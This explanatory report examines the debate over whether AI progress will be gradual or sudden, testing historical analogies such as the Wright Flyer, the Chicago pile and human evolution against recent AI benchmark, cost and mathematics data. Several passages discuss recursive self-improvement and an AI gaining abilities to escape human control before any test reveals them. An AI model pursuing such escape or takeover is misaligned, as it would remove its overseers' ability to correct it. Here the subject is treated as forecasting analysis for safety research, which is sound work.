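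In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano replied that people had to make the Wright Flyer much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as they did so. He thought this was closely related to why so few people had been working on flight. An early plane was worth very little, so hardly anyone competed to build one, and a pair of bicycle makers could build the first. An invention that promised a large immediate return would have attracted many more people, who would have found the intermediate steps.

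The Atlantic record mostly supports him. Planes took 16 years after the Flyer to cross the Atlantic, and the crossing was a prize attempt in a converted bomber. Travellers went on taking ships for years. The speed record jumped by three and a half centuries' worth of progress while the value of air travel across the Atlantic hardly changed, much as the gradualists' economic argument would suggest. The missile fits that argument less well, because a country with 24 minutes' warning of an attack is in a very different position from one with 14 hours.

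In a further discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger asked whether the Wrights had known a secret, something important that others had missed. Christiano thought they knew "a bit of stuff", but said that making anything valuable generally takes a great deal of accumulated knowledge. He added, with slightly less confidence, that more people work on a problem when the returns are bigger. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but denied that this establishes Christiano's conclusion, because sometimes the work takes only 20 or 200 people and has no useful predecessor.

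He had earlier argued that heavy spending on AI might not prevent a jump. The Flyer accounted for a tiny share of all spending on transport, and the first nuclear pile for a tiny share of all military research. According to Yudkowsky and Christiano, AI could attract a trillion dollars of investment and the decisive system could still be an odd prototype from the edge of the field. This is possible, but the precedents are weaker evidence for it the more of the field investors are searching, since nobody was spending billions on heavier-than-air flight in 1903.

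Bensinger questioned whether we can learn anything from the poor quality of most first versions. In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, he argued that physics doesn't depend on what people consider impressive. The effect of the first plane, the first nuclear bomb and the first AGI depends on what flight, chain reactions and general intelligence allow, however feeble the first steam engines and telescopes were. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that those feeble first versions may still have an unknown common cause. He would start from a probability of about 5 percent that a new technology is an exception, and raise it if he learned that the technology rests on entirely new physics, as the atomic bomb did. He saw no equivalent in AI. Bensinger proposed the human mind as an equivalent, because this form of general intelligence has already taken over the world once.

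Christiano treated the bomb as the outer limit of what looked plausible for AI. In the conversation with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky did not rely on the bomb as a precedent. He said he expected AGI to differ from earlier technologies, and that he would worry about it far less if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons.

### The Chicago pile and AI that improves itself

His other nuclear example illustrates how such a difference could arise. In 1942 a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor beneath the stands of a rackets court at the University of Chicago. It consisted of 45,000 graphite blocks, 4.9 tonnes of uranium metal and 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote.

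Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. At the critical mass k is 1, and above that the reaction grows. In the essay *cascades cycles insight*, Yudkowsky gives k for the first critical reaction as 1.0006. Fermi ran the pile for 28 minutes, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, so it grew about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings.

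If k had been 0.9994, each starting neutron would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in all, or 1/(1 − k), before the chain ended. The two values differ by about a tenth of one percent. Yudkowsky wrote that if Fermi had merely assumed that 57 layers of bricks would behave much like 56, it would have gone badly for students in Chicago.

He called the analogy with AI inexact. In the AI version, a system that is poor at AI research finds a few improvements to itself and runs out, while a slightly better one finds improvements that help it find at least as many more, so it keeps improving. Recursive self-improvement would then have a threshold. Christiano had argued that mediocre self-improvement would come before excellent self-improvement. Yudkowsky answered, in his transcript with Christiano, that the interval could be a month or even an hour. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being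 mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution.

The pile's behavior was less sudden than this analogy suggests. By the same formula, one neutron leads to about 100 in all when k is 0.99 and about 1,000 when k is 0.999, so a pile becomes steadily more active as it approaches the critical point. Fermi could calculate what would happen. Once he passed the critical point, the reaction took two minutes to double because he had passed it by so little. A self-improving AI could also start slowly, depending on how long each round of improvement takes.

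Christiano expected roughly that. He thought AI would take over AI research when it was about as fast as the human researchers. If AI had made the field twice as productive, another doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. He asked why AI should overtake people only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling them still took a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to tell when AI had caught up with the human researchers.

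In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander questioned the metaphor of an AI going critical like a nuclear pile. Neutrons escape from a pile, but an AI keeps the improvements it makes, so any AI that can keep improving itself is already "critical" in some sense. He thought it more useful to ask whether each breakthrough would take longer than the last because the easy ones were gone, or less time because the AI had become smarter.

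Grace pointed out in 2015 that the historical jump in explosive power does not support the analogy. The jump came from the move to nuclear energy rather than from chain reactions, which older explosives also used. She saw no obvious counterpart to that move in AI.

At that time she also doubted that the critical mass explained much of the jump, though she later gave it a larger role. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if weapons had improved gradually over those years, they would have made about a thousand years of normal progress every year. Whether AI will improve itself explosively depends on how AI research responds to better AI researchers, not on the properties of uranium.

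### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky puts more weight on the evolution of humans, which he considers the closest precedent because it is the only known case of general intelligence appearing. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world.

Alexander's essay compares the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans, each of which roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. The second step took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same fraction of the time since AI began as a field in the mid-1950s is about one year. Alexander called this comparison very forced, and it is, because there is no reason to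 expect the two histories to run in proportion.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and skill at science or toolmaking contributed little to that. A few simple changes could therefore have made them far better at technology, but for a long time selection did not favor those changes. He argued that progress is smooth in whatever a process selects for and can be very sudden in everything else. AI developers are selecting for usefulness, so they should pick up such easy gains as they go. Alexander illustrated the argument with a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but few companies would neglect sales for that long.

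In the transcript from Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky conceded that AI's path should look at least somewhat different from evolution's, since developers are aiming for generality and evolution was not. But he argued that evolution works by adding genes, and not very many genes separate humans from chimpanzees. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some fairly small change to a mind must open up an enormous range of abilities at once. He considered this a fact about minds, regardless of what evolution was selecting for, and thought AI developers could come across the same change.

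Christiano had also put a limit on how much the ape precedent can prove. On his explanation, evolution would produce such a leap even if AI progress is going to be smooth. If p is the probability that this explanation is right, judged before looking at the apes, the precedent can multiply the odds of a jump in AI by at most 1/p. For example, if p is one half, it can raise a starting probability of 10 percent to at most about 18 percent. Yudkowsky objected that theories made to explain away the few contrary cases often don't deserve a high prior probability. If p is only one tenth, the limit rises to about 53 percent.

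Christiano's explanation seems too natural to deserve only one tenth, because breeders and engineers often see neglected traits change quickly. But it doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's small change. Developers who select for usefulness are likely to look for that change early, while their systems are still weak in other ways, but they may not find it then.

### Engines and computing power

People have also used flight to forecast when powerful AI will arrive, not just how suddenly. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to people who think AGI must be far away because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. All of this was true of birds in 1900, and the Wrights flew three years later, while birds were still poorly understood. Kokotajlo argued that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful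 one would serve human purposes nearly as well.

Would-be aviators had lacked an engine powerful enough for its weight, so someone trying to predict the date of the first flight would have done better to follow progress in engines than in ornithology. Kokotajlo proposed that computing power plays the same role for AI. He considered it reasonable to use the human brain, and the amount of computation it performs over a lifetime of learning, as a rough guide to how much AI would need. A forecaster can then extend the trend in computing power to estimate when AI will arrive, without a theory of how the brain works.

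The main objection is that a good enough engine was not all an aeroplane needed. The Wrights also had to learn how to keep a plane under control, and they built a wind tunnel to test their wings. Yudkowsky, who does not dispute that AGI could come soon, lists their attention to stability and their wind tunnel among his examples of a key insight that made a technology work. Engines look like the missing ingredient partly because the others arrived at about the same time. If AI still needs an idea that nobody has had, the trend in computing power gives the earliest plausible date for AGI but is little help in predicting how long the idea will take.

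## Where the two sides part, and what AI's own record shows

Kokotajlo's comparison with aircraft engines assumes that AI is a machine much like other machines. Shah and Bensinger argued over that assumption for several days in 2021, and much of the wider disagreement about jumps stems from it.

### Whether general intelligence is a new kind of thing

Shah's starting figure of 5 percent is a base rate, which assumes that one technology in twenty had a large effect on the world as soon as it appeared. Shah compared it to a randomly generated claim that a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. Most people have no such skeleton, so the claim's probability should start below 10 percent. It should rise a little if we learn that Alice loves Halloween, and a lot if we learn that she runs a haunted house every year.

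Shah knew of no comparable fact about AI. He saw no difference in kind between a human brain and the image-recognition networks of the time. He also asked why AI reaching human level should be treated as more special than the first bridge longer than ten metres.

Bensinger thought the base rate no longer matters once you know what people are building. He compared Shah's reasoning to going into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. He used "AGI" to mean AI with whatever ability lets humans do biochemistry and particle physics, neither of which existed in the environment where humans evolved. Humans, who have that ability, have already taken over the world, so he saw little use in asking how often technologies in general do so.

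The bookshop example only works if you know you are in a bookshop. Bensinger accepted that current AI systems might turn out to be scaled-down versions of human minds, and that AGI might follow a long chain of slightly less general predecessors, but he insisted that facts about computer science and human thought would have to establish this. Shah thought most of the dispute was about whether AGI needs anything as new as nuclear physics was, and guessed that it doesn't, especially if it arrives soon.

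Events since then have supported Shah on this point. The best-known language model in 2021 was GPT-3. Its successors now solve famous open problems in mathematics, largely because developers made language models bigger and trained them in new ways. Nobody has identified a discovery along the way comparable to that of the atomic nucleus. Bensinger's side can still answer that today's systems lack some ingredient, and that an AI with it would be different in kind.

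The two sides' probabilities differ less than their rhetoric does. Bensinger said he would be puzzled by someone who gave a sudden arrival a probability as low as 5 percent, but not by someone who gave it 25. Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. To move from 5 percent to 25, a forecaster needs evidence about AI that is roughly six times as likely if AGI arrives suddenly as if it doesn't.

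Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought Bensinger was underrating history. He accepted that facts about physics may have little to do with facts about intelligence, but argued that past cases also show how people make discoveries and judge new technologies. If great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need one. And if people usually overestimate how much a new technology differs from older ones, they may be doing so again with AI.

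Bensinger replied that none of this would have told anyone in 1800 how powerful a nuclear bomb would be, while even a little physics, however uncertain, would have. He is right about the power of the bomb. But Ngo's points are about whether people will build useful weaker systems first, which depends on human effort as well as on the nature of intelligence.

### Which metric counts, and for whom

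An anonymous commenter on Korzekwa's essay for AI Impacts made the more basic complaint that, for any invention, a historian can find some metric and some period over which progress looks smooth. The commenter argued that a thesis nothing could contradict "explains everything and therefore nothing." Even if an AI improved itself into a superintelligence overnight, the commenter wrote, someone could plot each version against the last and claim there had been no discontinuity.

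Some of the historical data support this. AI Impacts reports that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Land speed records contain no discontinuity against a single straight line, but four when the researchers split the history into several lines. Nuclear weapons are a clearer case of a discontinuity, because they were far ahead of every trend the group tried.

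The complaint applies equally to people who expect jumps. To counter Korzekwa's claim that first versions are usually poor, the commenter said that the first Atlantic telegraph cable cut the delay in sending a message more than ten-million-fold as soon as it was switched on. By another measure the cable was poor, since it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Korzekwa replied to the commenter that he was describing what usually happens, not what always happens. He added that the history of nuclear weapons should make people more worried about AGI.

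The commenter would rather have forecasters study the underlying science. Early measurements of atomic masses could have shown how much energy a nuclear weapon might release, which no trend in explosives would have revealed. This is good advice where the science exists, but nobody has comparable data for predicting how powerful a mind will be from its design.

Scott Alexander used invented numbers to show how one history can look both smooth and sudden. In his example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Anyone who later works out the right metric will find the same rate of progress throughout.

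Matthew Barnett, a commenter, pointed out that GPT-3 had roughly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. Gwern replied that you can't tell from a score of 0.80 that a model will be useful, when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a joke. A forecaster might be able to use the trend to predict when a model will reach a given score, but not what that model will be able to do.

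Christiano was unimpressed. He was willing to forecast jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and said that if Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures, Yudkowsky should propose another that people could use. Naming a metric in advance is the best protection against hindsight, since it allows a forecaster to be proved wrong. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, though, because the abilities that would let an AI escape human control may have no reliable test until it is too late, while the revenue an investor cares about is recorded every quarter.

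The two did later find a question they disagreed on, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold standard in mid-2025. Since Yudkowsky thought this result about twice as likely as Christiano did, it should about double the odds in his favour. It supports the claim that progress was faster than Christiano expected more strongly than the claim that it was less smooth.

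### Whether analogies make good forecasts

Alexander parodied the debate as "reference class tennis", after an old joke about people hitting analogies back and forth. In his parody, one side says AI will be slow because it is an economic change like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans. The first side then calls it an invention like the computer, so it will be slow, and the second calls it an invention like the nuclear bomb, so it will be fast. By the end, one side is arguing that AI is slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other that it is fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger.

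A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new one. There are so many possible classes that a forecaster can get any answer by choosing among them. Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion in 2013 and argued for reasoning directly about how AI would work. Alexander sympathised, but complained that Yudkowsky still kept making comparisons with chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky also drew an analogy with people. He said gradualist reasoning implies that someone among billions of humans was 90 percent as good as Steve Jobs at running Apple, yet Jobs had searched and found nobody. Ngo asked for a source, which turned out to be Yudkowsky's memory of a recent conversation, and noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Christiano saw no conflict between technologies improving gradually and people differing greatly. He expected future AI to progress like past AI, which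 he thought was a much closer comparison than a company's search for a new chief executive.

There is some experimental evidence that analogies can help if people use them with more discipline. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts. Some gave only their judgement. Others listed similar past cases, rated how closely each resembled the new conflict, and matched each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new one. An administrator then derived the forecast from those answers, so the experts could not adjust it to suit their hunches.

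Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. Working together didn't improve accuracy.

These results concern human conflicts, which resemble one another far more than AI resembles an aeroplane. The experts also chose from a short list of outcomes, while an AI forecaster has to estimate the size and date of something new. The results for the most accurate group are the least relevant to AI, because that group had direct experience of its analogies, and nobody has direct experience of a previous AGI or of human evolution. The procedure does suggest a remedy for reference class tennis. Forecasters could list every case they consider relevant and rate its similarity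 to AI before working out which side the cases favour.

### What the measurements of AI show

AI's own past, the comparison Christiano prefers, appears to give gradualists some support, though part of the evidence is thin. The rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever jumping ahead by ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to take up the technique, did not put the error rate ten years ahead of trend either. But the contest began only in 2010, so that trend was based on just two years of history.

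Yudkowsky's counterexamples were AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alexander accepted that both were discontinuous improvements on earlier programs. Christiano attributed them, like the Wright Flyer, to a lack of people working on the problem. He expected fewer such surprises once AI attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. AI has since attracted that much, so more recent measurements are a fairer test of his view.

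METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it reported that the length of task models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In December 2025 it reported that the top score had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That is a marked acceleration, but not a jump ahead of trend.

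The ten-year rule is a very weak test for a technology that improves this quickly. Ten years at METR's rate is about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold increase. To count as a discontinuity, a model that can do one-hour tasks would have to be followed directly by one that can do 145,000-hour tasks, about 70 years of full-time work. A jump from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks would still count as continuous progress.

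The same problem affects costs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They compare this with the rates at which other technologies became cheaper:

| Technology | How many times faster AI's cost has fallen |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 |
| Computing power | 6 |
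| Lithium batteries | 18 |
| Electricity (century to 1973) | 54 |

In the most striking example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months. At the trend rate of 13-fold a year, that 725-fold drop amounts to about 2.6 years of progress, so it is only about one year ahead of trend. A ten-year jump would require a drop of more than 100 billion-fold.

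The rate depends on the metric. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that costs fell faster on the mathematics than on the games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two other mathematics tests that range from about 3-fold to about 25-fold a year. A commenter on the Epoch AI article objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, which makes the technology look cheaper than it is. Selling at a loss can explain only a little of the fall. A company that charges half its costs lowers the price twofold, while a 13-fold annual fall compounds to about 2,200-fold in three years.

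These figures fit the gradualists' economic argument about value for money. But the cost of reaching a score can be measured only once some model can reach it, so a cost trend cannot show the moment when AI first becomes able to do something. In mathematics, that moment seems to have come in 2026.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

To measure the change, djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in about six months of 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

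This report's own calculation applies AI Impacts' rules to djbinder's count. Mathematicians resolved at most 31 of the problems in the 34 years of the earlier period, or about 0.91 a year. At that pace, 32 more would take at least 35 years. Subtracting the half year that passed leaves a discontinuity of at least 34 years. It would count as large only if mathematicians had resolved ten or fewer problems in the earlier period.

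Recording the problems one at a time changes the answer. Each solution then adds about 1.1 years of progress at the old pace, far less than ten, and the method would switch to the faster pace after the second quick solution. The same events therefore appear as a 34-year jump in a table with one row per six months, but as a sharp change of pace in a table with one row per problem.

Counting every solution as a separate advance is somewhat artificial, because a single model can produce many of them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems it had given to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rate as the most important. Each result took, on average, about as much computing power as an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber uses in three hours. The model looks more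 like one invention with many uses than like hundreds of inventions, although OpenAI chose to release all the results on the same day.

A more serious doubt concerns the choice of metric. People are discussing the number of famous problems solved because it shot up, and a metric chosen for that reason will nearly always contain a jump. The count also weights every problem equally, including the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved on 20 November. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much AI has sped up discovery, uses lists that mathematicians compiled beforehand, such as Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. Nobody could have picked those lists to make AI progress look sudden, though METR still calls the metric crude.

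Steady progress could have produced the whole jump. As a made-up example, suppose that the longest problem an AI can solve, measured by the time a skilled mathematician would need, doubles every seven months. Suppose also that the 100 famous problems would each take one mathematician between 5 and 80 years, with 25 problems in each doubling of that range. An AI that starts with one-minute problems would score zero for about 19 doublings, or eleven years, until it reached the easiest problem on the list. It would then solve 25 problems every seven months until none were left, though its underlying ability had grown at the same rate throughout.

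The threshold exists because mathematicians have already solved the easier problems. An AI that is still catching up with them adds nothing to the list of solved problems, just as planes had no effect on the Atlantic speed record until they had the range to cross. AI's path looks much like this. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years ago, nearly matched the best secondary-school competitors last year, and this May disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points.

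Some people did see the threshold coming. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems, noted that by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems designed for top human experts, and predicted that it would probably soon solve some that no human had. This supports Christiano's view that ordinary benchmarks give warning. But the prediction did not specify how many problems AI would solve, so it was as consistent with a handful of solutions as with dozens.

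The change did not feel predictable to people doing mathematics either. dynomight (2026) wrote *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* in October because people might later tell themselves that it had all been obvious. It describes language models going from "interesting toys" in the summer of 2025 to "holy god" in early 2026. Even so, dynomight estimates a personal productivity gain of only about 50 percent. AI can do some work in minutes that used to take hours, but a mathematician still has to think of theorems worth proving and understand the results. Similarly, a plane that flew ten times faster would not make a trip from London to Rome nearly ten times faster, because the passenger would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.
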